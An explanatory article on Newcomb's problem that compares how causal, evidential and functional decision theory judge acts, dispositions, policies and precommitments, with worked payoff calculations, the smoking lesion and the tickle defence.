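# Choosing a decision procedure as a policy: causal, evidential and functional decision theory

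## Newcomb's problem and the difference between an act and a policy

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will lead to. The standard advice is to average the values of each option's possible results, weighted by probability, and take the option with the highest average. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an act is rational if it has the best expected causal consequences. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an act is rational if expected utility, conditional on performing it, is highest. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival, an agent should choose the best output for the decision function she implements, wherever that function runs, including inside somebody else's model of her.

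In most everyday decisions, all three theories lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when the payoff depends on something that correlates with the agent's choice but isn't caused by it, such as an earlier prediction of that choice. These decisions are called Newcomb-style cases, after the puzzle that started the debate. The dispute is over both which act is right and what a theory of rationality should judge: the single act, the lasting disposition behind it, a general policy, or the whole method by which the agent decides.

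William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, came up with the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mathematician both men knew. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 article, and so many papers followed that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

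### The problem

In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asked readers to imagine a being that has never, as far as they know, wrongly predicted one of their choices, and whose predictions they trust enormously. Later writers often give a figure for the being's accuracy. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

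The agent stands in front of two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago the predictor predicted her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the opaque box, it put the $1,000,000 inside, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left the opaque box empty. Then it went away. The agent knows all of this except what the prediction was.

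| | Predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Much of the argument depends on conditions that the short version of the problem leaves out. Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, states them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026). Nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the agent starts to deliberate, and the predictor works from evidence about her and cannot see the future. She plays once, so she has no reputation to build. She cares only about the money, and twice the money is worth twice as much to her.

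Neal also requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. A high overall success rate would not be enough, because the predictor must be able to tell the two groups apart. If 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor that always guessed "both" would be right 99% of the time, but its guess would carry no information about any particular person.

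### States, credences and dominance

Decision theorists lay out a choice in a table like the one above. The rows are acts, the options open to the agent. The columns are states, the ways the world might be that affect the result and that she is unsure about. An act and a state together determine an outcome. The agent has a credence in each state, which is her degree of belief expressed as a probability. She also assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how much she values it. To get an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

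Dominance is a shortcut that needs no probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every state. In each column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing.

Dominance reasoning can go badly wrong, though, when the choice affects how likely the outcomes are. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Whether she is going to pass or fail, she has more fun if she doesn't study, so not studying dominates. But studying changes her chance of passing. Suppose she gives herself a 90% chance if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, and values passing with fun at 5, passing without fun at 1, failing with fun at −2 and failing without fun at −8. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6, so she should study.

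Dominance reasoning is safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and "independent" can mean two things here. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if the agent's credence in the state doesn't change when she supposes that she performs the act. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. The student's states fail both tests. Newcomb's states pass the causal test, because the predictor has already made the prediction and set up the boxes, but they fail the probabilistic test, because learning that someone took only one box makes it very likely that the opaque box was full.

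Many of the readers whose letters Scientific American (1974) summarised objected that the dominance argument assumes probabilistic independence, which the puzzle does not supply. Whether the objection succeeds depends on which kind of independence dominance requires. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says the two older theories differ only on this question, with EDT requiring probabilistic independence and CDT requiring causal independence. An act is causally dominated if it does worse than some alternative in every state that the agent cannot causally affect, and both camps can agree that one-boxing is causally dominated.

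### The two formulas

A follower of EDT calculates with ordinary conditional probabilities:

Evidential expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes". P(outcome | act) is the agent's credence in the outcome on the supposition that she performs the act, and it equals P(outcome and act) divided by P(act). (If she is already certain that she will not perform the act, she would be dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares accordingly make an exception for an agent who is sure from the outset that she will two-box: the standard form of EDT does not tell her to take one box.) With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and one unit of utility per dollar, the sums are:

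- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential reasoner takes one box, and the margin is enormous.

A follower of CDT replaces the conditional probability with a causal one:

Causal expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

The "do" means that the agent supposes she performs the act and lets its effects follow, while holding fixed everything the act does not influence. An older formulation, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, uses the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent performed the act. Lewis later developed his own version, in which the agent divides her credence among complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on her act, and averages over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision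 Theory* compares these formulations and finds that they yield the same choice in Newcomb's problem.

The agent's choice does not affect the opaque box, so her credence q that it is full must be the same in both calculations.

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

In causal decision theory, taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever probability q the agent assigns to the opaque box containing $1 million. If she is nearly sure that she will two-box, and so puts q at 0.01, she compares $10,000 for one box with $11,000 for two. If she is nearly sure that she will one-box, she puts q at 0.99 and compares $990,000 with $991,000.

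It is tempting to think that the conflict needs an almost infallible predictor. It does not. Write R for the predictor's accuracy. The evidential value of one-boxing is then R × $1,000,000, and that of two-boxing is (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One-boxing is ahead when

R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, that is, when R > 0.5005.

EDT and CDT therefore disagree whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. The threshold is so close to 50% because $1,000,000 is so much larger than $1,000. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 75%.

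The low threshold bears on the common complaint that Newcomb's problem is science fiction and so irrelevant to real choices. Neal argues that a predictor with good but imperfect accuracy could exist today, since it would only have to exploit statistical patterns in how different kinds of people choose. A near-perfect predictor, in Neal's view, would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. Some Newcomb-style cases have no predictor. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who reason in exactly the same way must each decide, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares choose, each twin faces the same four sums as in the table above, with cooperating in place of one-boxing and the other twin's choice in place of the prediction.

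### Four things to judge, and two times to judge them

Both formulas above assign values to acts. But someone who says it is rational to be a one-boxer may be evaluating something other than an act, and there are at least four possibilities.

- An act is the single thing that the agent does on one occasion, such as picking up the opaque box and leaving the other.
- A disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. She may have it from habit, or from a vow, or because she thought the problem through years ago, and she still has it when she is asleep.
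- A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation or observation she may meet. "Take one box if the sum in view is under $10,000, otherwise take both" is a policy. Someone could follow it all her life and never once take both boxes.
- A decision procedure is the method by which she gets from her beliefs and aims to an act. Working through the EDT formula is one such method. Tossing a coin is another, if a poor one.

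A verdict on an act does not automatically carry over to the procedure that chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a procedure that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet. If the options are labelled "one box" and "two boxes", it picks one box. A predictor who knew this would fill the opaque box. The alphabetical chooser would then take the same act as the evidential reasoner and win the same million, but nobody would recommend its procedure.

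It also matters when the agent evaluates her options. Suppose that, before the predictor examines her, someone offers her a contract that will force her to take one box. Signing it would be a precommitment, a step taken in advance that makes a later act certain or nearly so. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT would eagerly accept, because signing now causes the predictor to expect one box. By her own causal formula, she can expect $990,000 if she signs and $11,000 if she remains a predictable two-boxer, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract. Now suppose that the offer comes an hour after the predictor has left. She should turn it down even if it is free, because the contract can no longer affect what is in the opaque box and would only cost her the $1,000 in the other one.

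Her theory and aims have not changed in that hour, but the set of things her choice can influence has. Ex ante evaluation means judging a policy by its expected utility before the prediction or observation. In Newcomb's problem, it favours one-boxing by a wide margin, even on purely causal grounds. Judging the act at the moment of action, on the same grounds, favours two-boxing.

In many versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent has no chance to prepare. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, for example, a demon scans her brain the night before, without her knowing at the time. A theorist can still ask which policy would have served her best, but she never got to choose one. Decision theorists disagree about how much the answer should matter to her when she faces the boxes.

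One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on two facts. Before the prediction, being the sort of person who takes one box is worth about $979,000. At the moment of choice, taking both boxes gets $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains. They disagree about which of these facts bears on whether one-boxing is rational, and so about whether one-boxing is rational because being a one-boxer pays.

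Causal decision theorists generally hold that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their position, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box. Some of their opponents think an act is rational if the disposition behind it is. Evidential decision theorists don't need that premise, because one-boxing already scores higher on the EDT formula. Yudkowsky and Soares want the agent to ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. One-boxers of every kind also tend to point to their winnings, and two-boxers reply that the predictor is rewarding irrationality.

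### How philosophers divide

Nozick put the puzzle to a large number of people. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they divided about evenly over what it was, and that many thought the other half was "just being silly" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*).

Professional philosophers still divide. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the most recent PhilPapers Survey, a poll of academic philosophers' views, in 2020, and 1,785 people completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* put the number who skipped the Newcomb question, or did not know the problem well enough to answer, at 714, which is 40% of the total. Among the 1,071 who remained, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.2% toward one. About 31% gave some other response, a group that takes in the undecided. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could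 endorse more than one answer.)

Specialists favour two-boxing much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the answers by field, reports that 73% of decision theorists choose two boxes and 21% choose one. The sample is only 48 people, but the gap is too wide to put down to chance. Studying the arguments closely may lead people to two-boxing, or people who already find causal reasoning natural may be more likely to go into decision theory. The breakdown's writer, a convinced one-boxer, thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong".

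## Causal decision theory: a good disposition can produce an irrational act

Causal decision theorists have to explain how it can be rational to become a one-boxer and still irrational to take one box.

### The case for taking both boxes

The causal argument starts from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act open to her, what would happen if she performed it (Gibbard and Harper, 1981, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*). Her answers will be counterfactuals, sentences of the form "If I were to do this, that would happen". In Newcomb's problem she can't complete either counterfactual, because she doesn't know what is in the opaque box. But she can compare them, because she would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one contains.

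David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the dispute to two kinds of conditional. One-boxers rely on the indicative conditional that if they take one box, they will be millionaires. Two-boxers rely on the counterfactual that if they took only one box, they would be $1,000 poorer than they will be after taking both. Both can be true, just as it will probably rain if the needle on a barometer drops, but it doesn't follow that pushing the needle down would make it rain.

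A one-boxer might answer that if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and so the million would be there. This counterfactual runs backwards from the act to something earlier that would have had to be different. Lewis calls such counterfactuals "back-tracking" and doesn't let them guide choice. A causal theorist justifies this by saying that taking one box is not a way of getting the predictor to have done something else.

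On Lewis's view the agent is not choosing between a million and a thousand at all. Both of her options include the opaque box, so if the million is there she gets it either way, and "we have no choice between taking it and leaving it". All she controls is the extra thousand. (Lewis says much the same to one-boxers who point to their winnings: nobody ever offered him the choice of having a million.)

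Some people who accept this for a fairly good predictor change their minds if the predictor is certain to be right. They think the choice is then really between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the causal reply that someone who takes one box in that case is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both.

Nozick illustrated the argument with a friend who sits on the far side of the boxes and can see into the open back of the opaque one. The rules forbid the friend to speak, but the agent knows the friend would want her to take both boxes, because she gets a thousand more that way whether the opaque box holds a million or nothing. Neal asks why she shouldn't follow this advice even if the friend is imaginary.

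Neal also discusses a version by the philosopher John Pollock in which a laboratory test replaces the friend. Suppose the predictor bases its prediction on a gene that has one variant common among one-boxers and another common among two-boxers. The agent can pay $500 to learn which variant she has, and therefore what is in the opaque box. Pollock thinks it is obvious that she should take both boxes whatever the result. If so, she may as well take both without the test and save the $500.

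Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replies that the test changes the problem. Her act is evidence about the box before the test but not after it, so different acts can be rational at the two times. The same reply works against the silent friend, whose advice suits someone who can see into the box, which she can't. This position is consistent but uncomfortable, because the agent has to act against the known advice of somebody who wants exactly what she wants and has more information.

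### Commitments before and after the prediction

CDT applies to any act, including acquiring a disposition. A person might take a vow, sign a contract or train herself into a habit, and she can weigh the causal consequences of each as she would for any other act.

Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*, divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor obtains the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can influence whether the million goes into the box, and Burgess thinks she should commit to one-boxing. In the second stage she can't, and the rational choice is to take both boxes.

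One formula covers both stages. Suppose that a commitment, once made, is sure to hold, and that without it she would take both boxes. Then, on causal grounds:

Value of committing = (rise it causes in the chance of a full box) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The $1,000 is what she gives up by leaving the transparent box. With the 99% predictor, the first term is $980,000 for an early commitment and zero for a late one. Subtracting the $1,000 from the $980,000 gives $979,000, which is what the early contract was worth.

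An early commitment is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If the predictor is right only 51% of the time, committing raises that chance from 49% to 51%, for an expected net gain of $19,000.

She may also be unsure whether the predictor already has its information. If t is her credence that it doesn't, committing is worth t × $980,000 − $1,000, which is positive if t is above 1/980. So a causal reasoner who is 99.8% sure that she is too late should still commit, though she shouldn't once she is certain.

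What about someone who arrives unprepared? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's answer uses a distinction between two standards. Conditional rationality takes a person's circumstances as given, including any that she got into by mistake. Unconditional rationality counts the earlier mistakes against her. A causal theorist can concede that a maximally rational agent would have prepared for the predictor, and still hold that two-boxing is rational for an agent who didn't. Someone who has foolishly missed the last bus may be quite sensible to take a taxi. (William MacAskill's "Global CDT" generalises the approach, judging acts, dispositions and procedures each by their own causal effects.)

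James Joyce, a leading causal theorist, makes a related point in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) through a conversation between Rachel, who takes the $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse. Rachel can say yes, because she wishes she had faced Irene's options, with the million already waiting. But she doesn't think Irene chose well among those options, and in her place would have taken the $1,000 as well as the million.

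In the forum post *Newcomb's paradox complete solution*, the predictor scans the agent's brain at noon and she chooses at six. The post advises her to get into a one-boxing state of mind by noon if she can, and then to take both boxes at six if she can. If she succeeded, she would get $1,001,000. But if she plans at noon to take both boxes, she is already a two-boxer, and a good scan would presumably show it. The post's writer also doubts that people can make this switch.

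An honest resolution has difficulties too. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012), compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you needn't actually drink it to get the money. Burgess concludes that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. But it's hard to sincerely intend an act while expecting to have no reason to do it when the time comes, and a clear-headed causal reasoner knows at noon that at six she will see no reason to do what she resolved.

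So she would do better to change her incentives than to rely on willpower. Suppose that before noon she signs an enforceable promise to pay a friend $2,000 if she takes both boxes. At six, taking both would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking one, whatever the opaque box contains. CDT now recommends taking one box, and if she does, she owes her friend nothing.

### When commitment comes too late

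Commitment may stop helping long before anyone fills a box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give an extreme case in which the predictor bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth. They observe that CDT recommends two-boxing at any later point in her life, even if she is only making plans.

Suppose that at twenty she takes a binding vow to take one box. People who take such vows may well tend to have the genes that the predictor associates with one-boxing, and so tend to find the box full. But the vow doesn't give her those genes, so it costs her $1,000 without changing the chance that the box is full. A contract or a side bet would do no better. Parents who could select an embryo for its one-boxing genes would have a causal reason to do so, but the agent's genes are fixed before she can choose anything.

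For a causal theorist, no single policy is best ex ante, because which policy is best depends on the vantage point and on how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues use an evidential notion of the best advance policy, which favours one-boxing in the DNA case as well.

Neal's realistic predictor falls between the brain scan and the DNA test. It sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, then estimates how many people in each category take one box. In one example, 80% of people are in a large group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a small group in which 55% do. The predictor has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, so it randomises. Its best strategy is to predict one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one, which makes it right 77% of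 the time.

If a member of the large group resolves to take one box, and the resolution doesn't move her out of that group, her chance of a full box stays at 13.9% and she gives up $1,000. If she could instead get into the small group before the predictor classifies her, perhaps by skipping the philosophy course, her chance would rise to 100%. That move would be worth $861,000, and it wouldn't require her to become a one-boxer. Before a prediction, CDT recommends whatever will influence the predictor, so it recommends becoming a one-boxer only if the predictor can detect the change.

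(Someone who knew all these figures, and her own group, would no longer be in a Newcomb problem. Her choice would give her no further evidence about the box, and EDT would tell her to take both as well.)

### Why she needs time to think afterwards

Neal argues that a proper Newcomb problem must give the chooser ample time to deliberate after the predictor has filled the boxes, with pencil and paper if she wants them. She may have thought about the problem before, but she must be free, in the ordinary sense, to reconsider and reach a different conclusion.

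Neal calls this time crucial to the conflict between CDT and EDT. If she did all her thinking while the predictor was still gathering evidence, her reasoning might influence the prediction. Deciding on one box could then cause the million to be there, and CDT could recommend one-boxing too.

Neal mentions a proposal by the philosopher Peter Slezak to use brain recordings, which can detect some decisions 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of them. A predictor could set up the boxes in that interval. Neal finds it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. The problem is that the predictor would be detecting a decision the person had in effect already made, so deciding on one box would help cause the box to be full. Neal also criticizes a paper that sets a limit of one minute, arguing that if its argument really needs so short a limit, the paper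 refutes itself, since it must have taken more than a minute to write.

Some one-boxers deny that the later deliberation is as separate from the prediction as this suggests. Wolfgang Spohn treats the decision as made before the prediction, even if the agent has never considered the question, because considering it only brings out a view she already held. Viger, Hoefer and Viger compare a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's states of mind are coherent over time, and that this coherence links her eventual choice to how the predictor sees her.

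Neal answers that people can and do reconsider a view and come to the opposite one. This seems right for Neal's own predictor, which has no information about anyone's thoughts and is wrong about nearly a quarter of people in the example above. It is less convincing for a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000, because then either people seldom change their minds in front of the boxes or the predictor foresees those changes too.

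A causal theorist can give up this part of the argument, though, because even a choice that was bound to happen doesn't put money into a box that is already closed. Neal's claim that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts raises a more serious difficulty. The agent might then be the simulation, so she couldn't be sure that the boxes were filled before she began deliberating, and causal reasoning itself could favour taking only one box.

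### What a causal reasoner would turn herself into

Suppose a follower of CDT can permanently rewrite her own decision procedure at noon on Monday. She chooses the new procedure as she chooses everything else, by its expected causal consequences from then on. On Tuesday, two predictors, each right 99% of the time, will offer her the usual boxes. The early predictor scanned her brain at 11 a.m. on Monday, and the late one will scan it at 1 p.m. that day. Here is how her options compare with always taking both boxes.

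| Procedure adopted at noon | Early predictor (scan at 11:00) | Late predictor (scan at 13:00) |
|---|---|---|
| Always take both boxes | $0 | $0 |
| Always take one box | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| Take one box only if the scan came after the rewrite | $0 | +$979,000 |

She should choose the bottom row. The new procedure differs from CDT because on Tuesday it will make her leave the late predictor's $1,000 behind, when taking it could no longer do any harm. It also differs from a general policy of one-boxing, since it treats two identical pairs of boxes differently because of a two-hour gap on Monday.

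A causal theorist would say that the two hours matter because she could influence only the later prediction, although the distinction can look arbitrary. The timing of a prediction is only a rough guide to whether she could influence it. If the late predictor looked only at her DNA, or worked from an old scan, she should take both of its boxes as well.

If the early predictor is accurate, it will have foreseen this at eleven and left its opaque box empty. She can work that out at noon, but it doesn't change what she should do, because no procedure she adopts at noon will fill the box.

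### Parfit and rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. His argument is the best-known reason to think that CDT can be right even though a follower would, given the chance, turn herself into an agent who doesn't follow it.

In Parfit's main example, an armed robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe. The man has a drug that will make him thoroughly irrational for a short while, and he drinks it. When the robber threatens the children, the man says that he loves them and asks the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational, and it would be odd to call it rational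 just because a sensible decision led to it.

Another of Parfit's cases shows more clearly how it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. A man who reliably carries out his threats, whatever the cost to himself, uses a bomb to make his neighbour work for him. The neighbour acquires an equally reliable and visible disposition to ignore threats, and the demands stop. Then, through a lapse, the man threatens him once more. The neighbour ignores the threat, and the bomb kills them both. The neighbour was right to acquire the disposition, but acting on it this time was disastrous, and he could have foreseen that.

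Causal theorists think one-boxing fits the same pattern. Becoming a one-boxer and taking one box happen at different times and have different effects, so CDT can consistently recommend the first and reject the second, just as a theory of rationality can recommend taking Parfit's drug. David Gauthier, by contrast, held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

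The neighbour's disposition benefits him on all the days when nobody threatens him, and kills him on the one day when somebody makes a mistake. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the reward and the act almost always come together. An agent could take both boxes and find the million only if something in her make-up led her to two-box, and a good predictor would probably have noticed it. One-boxers conclude that it makes little sense to praise the disposition and condemn the act. A causal theorist can answer that having the disposition involves giving up the $1,000. Accepting that loss in advance can be well worthwhile, but giving up the money later can still be foolish if doing so no longer affects whether the agent gets the million.

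Some defenders of the causal view use a starker case, in which a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons too well. Everyone can agree that people in that demon's world would be better off reasoning badly, but nobody infers that bad reasoning is good reasoning. One-boxers object that the demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever the person goes on to do, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes it expects her to take. The objection has some force. The demon and drug cases show that a person can have good reason to become irrational, but they don't show that one-boxing is irrational. To show that, the causal theorist still needs the argument about the boxes.

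## Evidential decision theory: an act as evidence of what has been predicted

The causal argument for two-boxing requires the agent to keep her opinion about the opaque box fixed while she compares her options. Evidential decision theorists see no reason to keep it fixed, because her choice is evidence about what is in the box and they think she should use all the evidence she has.

### Choosing by news value

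The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In this theory, the value of an act is its news value, which is how much the agent would like to learn that she will perform it. Ahmed's *Evidential Decision Theory* summarizes the theory in one instruction: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." Studying for an exam is good news because it makes a pass more likely, and taking one box is good news because nearly everyone who does so finds a million. EDT gives studying no extra weight for helping to cause the pass, even though taking one box does not help cause the million to be there.

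In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) trace the disagreement between EDT and CDT to how they treat facts that an act doesn't influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. EDT, unlike CDT, lets the act change the probability of those facts.

If an agent wants to know how well she would do by taking one box, only the possibilities in which she takes one box are relevant, and in nearly all of those the million is there. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the general form of this evidential reasoning. If an act is more likely under some hidden states of the world than under others, performing it provides information about the hidden state, regardless of the causal relation between them.

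EDT also needs fewer concepts than causal decision theory. It uses probabilities and utilities but not causation, a notion Bertrand Russell thought so confused that philosophers should drop the word. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that, on Jeffrey's account of utility, an act's evidential expected utility is its desirability. Causal theorists must therefore say that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts.

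People tend to imagine that their decisions come from a part of them that can intervene in the world without being subject to it. Ahmed thinks that outside influences act on decision-making just as they act on digestion, and that only EDT takes this fully into account. If he is right, it is no surprise that a choice can be a symptom of those influences.

### How a dominated act can be rational

Evidentialists accept that one-boxing is causally dominated, but they object to the usual table, whose states are not probabilistically independent of the acts. The same decision fits in a different one:

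| | Prediction is right | Prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If the predictor is 99% accurate about both kinds of chooser, the agent's credence that the prediction is right stays at 99% whichever act she supposes she performs. The states are now probabilistically independent of the acts, as the evidentialist requires, and neither act dominates. A causal theorist will in turn reject this table because its states are not causally independent of the acts. The predictor has already made the prediction, so the agent's act settles whether it is right.

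Ahmed has tried to break this deadlock with bets in which following causal dominance looks foolish. Kment discusses one of them in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. The agent is certain of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. She must raise her arm or keep it down, and either way she is betting on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws guarantee that she keeps her arm down.

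| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

She cannot influence yesterday or the laws, and in each column she does $9 better by raising her arm. But if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she keeps it down, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes, and Kment agrees, that she should keep it down, although that act is causally dominated. Some causal theorists could avoid this objection by changing their account of counterfactuals, but Kment constructs a similar bet that raises the same problem for the revised theory.

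This is good evidence against the standard causal theories, but it supports one-boxing less strongly. In the bet, the agent can't win the $10, because she can't raise her arm if the past and the laws rule it out, whereas in Newcomb's problem it is possible, though unusual, for a two-boxer to find the million. Kment therefore proposes a mixed theory. The agent evaluates her options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine her act, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the results, weighted by her credence in each assumption.

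### The smoking lesion

The best-known objection to EDT is set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. (Everitt and colleagues find the example confusing, since everybody knows that smoking does cause cancer. They prefer a parasite that makes its hosts unwell and also fond of cats, and ask whether to stroke a kitten.)

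*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* works through a case of this kind, with a gene in place of the lesion. Smoking is worth 1 to the agent and cancer costs her 10, so that smoking with cancer has a utility of −9. Her credence that she will get cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. The evidential values are:

- Smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Refrain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

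So it seems a follower of EDT should refrain from smoking. A causal theorist uses the same credence in cancer, c, for both options. The expected utility is then 1 − 10c for smoking and −10c for refraining, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is.

Someone who refrains for the evidential reason gives up a pleasure and is no healthier for it. All she has avoided is a piece of bad news about a condition she either has or hasn't. David Lewis accused EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news", and many causal theorists regard the lesion as the plainest example. They add that one-boxing is the same mistake with money. (Functional decision theorists smoke and take one box, on the ground that a lesion, unlike a predictor, doesn't model anyone's reasoning.)

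### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can reply by accepting the causal verdict about smoking and trying to reach it by evidential means. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this reply in the early 1980s, and *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) states it in terms of probabilities. Applied to the lesion case, the argument is as follows.

1. The lesion can influence a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Write T for a full description of these. Given T, she is as likely to smoke without the lesion as with it: P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion).
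2. She knows T by introspection, so it is already part of her evidence, and for her P(smoke | lesion) = P(smoke | no lesion).
3. Probabilistic independence holds in both directions, so P(lesion | smoke) = P(lesion | refrain).
4. Smoking and cancer are correlated only through the lesion, so P(cancer | smoke) = P(cancer | refrain).

Philosophers say that T "screens off" the act from the cancer. Suppose a woman notices a strong craving and therefore puts her chance of cancer at 80%. Lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about cancer, so the chance stays at 80% whether or not she smokes, and smoking scores −7 against −8 for refraining. If she notices no craving and puts the chance at 20%, smoking scores −1 and refraining −2. EDT now recommends smoking in both cases.

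The tickle defence is named after an imagined bodily signal. If a tickle in the agent's little finger always indicated that the million was in the box, her choice would give her no further evidence about it. Eells argued that a reflective agent doesn't need a real tickle, because her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, plays the same role.

The four steps also apply to Newcomb's problem, which creates a difficulty for one-boxers. If the predictor relies on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Eells and Jeffrey welcomed this result because they wanted EDT to match causal intuitions. An evidentialist who endorses both smoking and one-boxing has to say that introspection removes the correlation in the smoking case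 but not in Newcomb's problem.

A defender of EDT can reasonably say that a smoker can feel a craving, whereas a good predictor may draw on traits that nobody can find by introspection. But the objector can then describe a lesion that pushes people towards smoking in a way they can't detect. The correlation would remain however carefully they examined themselves, and EDT would again recommend giving up a harmless pleasure.

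### Deliberating towards two boxes

Eells assumed that an agent who thinks long enough will know her own mind and see the correlation disappear. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled how she might reach that point and found that she can get stuck before she does. In his model, she gradually becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher news value. Skyrms also assumed that the correlation between her act and the box fades only as she becomes certain which act she will perform.

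With the usual payoffs, the two acts have equal news value when

P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes) = 0.001.

An undecided agent starts with a gap much larger than 0.001, so she leans towards taking one box. As she grows surer that she will, the gap narrows, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts have equal expected value and she stops. She is then nearly certain that she will take one box. Only someone who was almost sure from the start that she would take both boxes ends up certain that she will.

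Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that the agent has no good reason to stop deliberating at the tie, because while any correlation remains, she might still learn something about how she decides. In Huttegger's model, the gap therefore keeps shrinking as long as she deliberates, whichever way she is leaning. She may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001, taking both has the higher news value, and she begins to lean towards that instead. Wherever she begins, she ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

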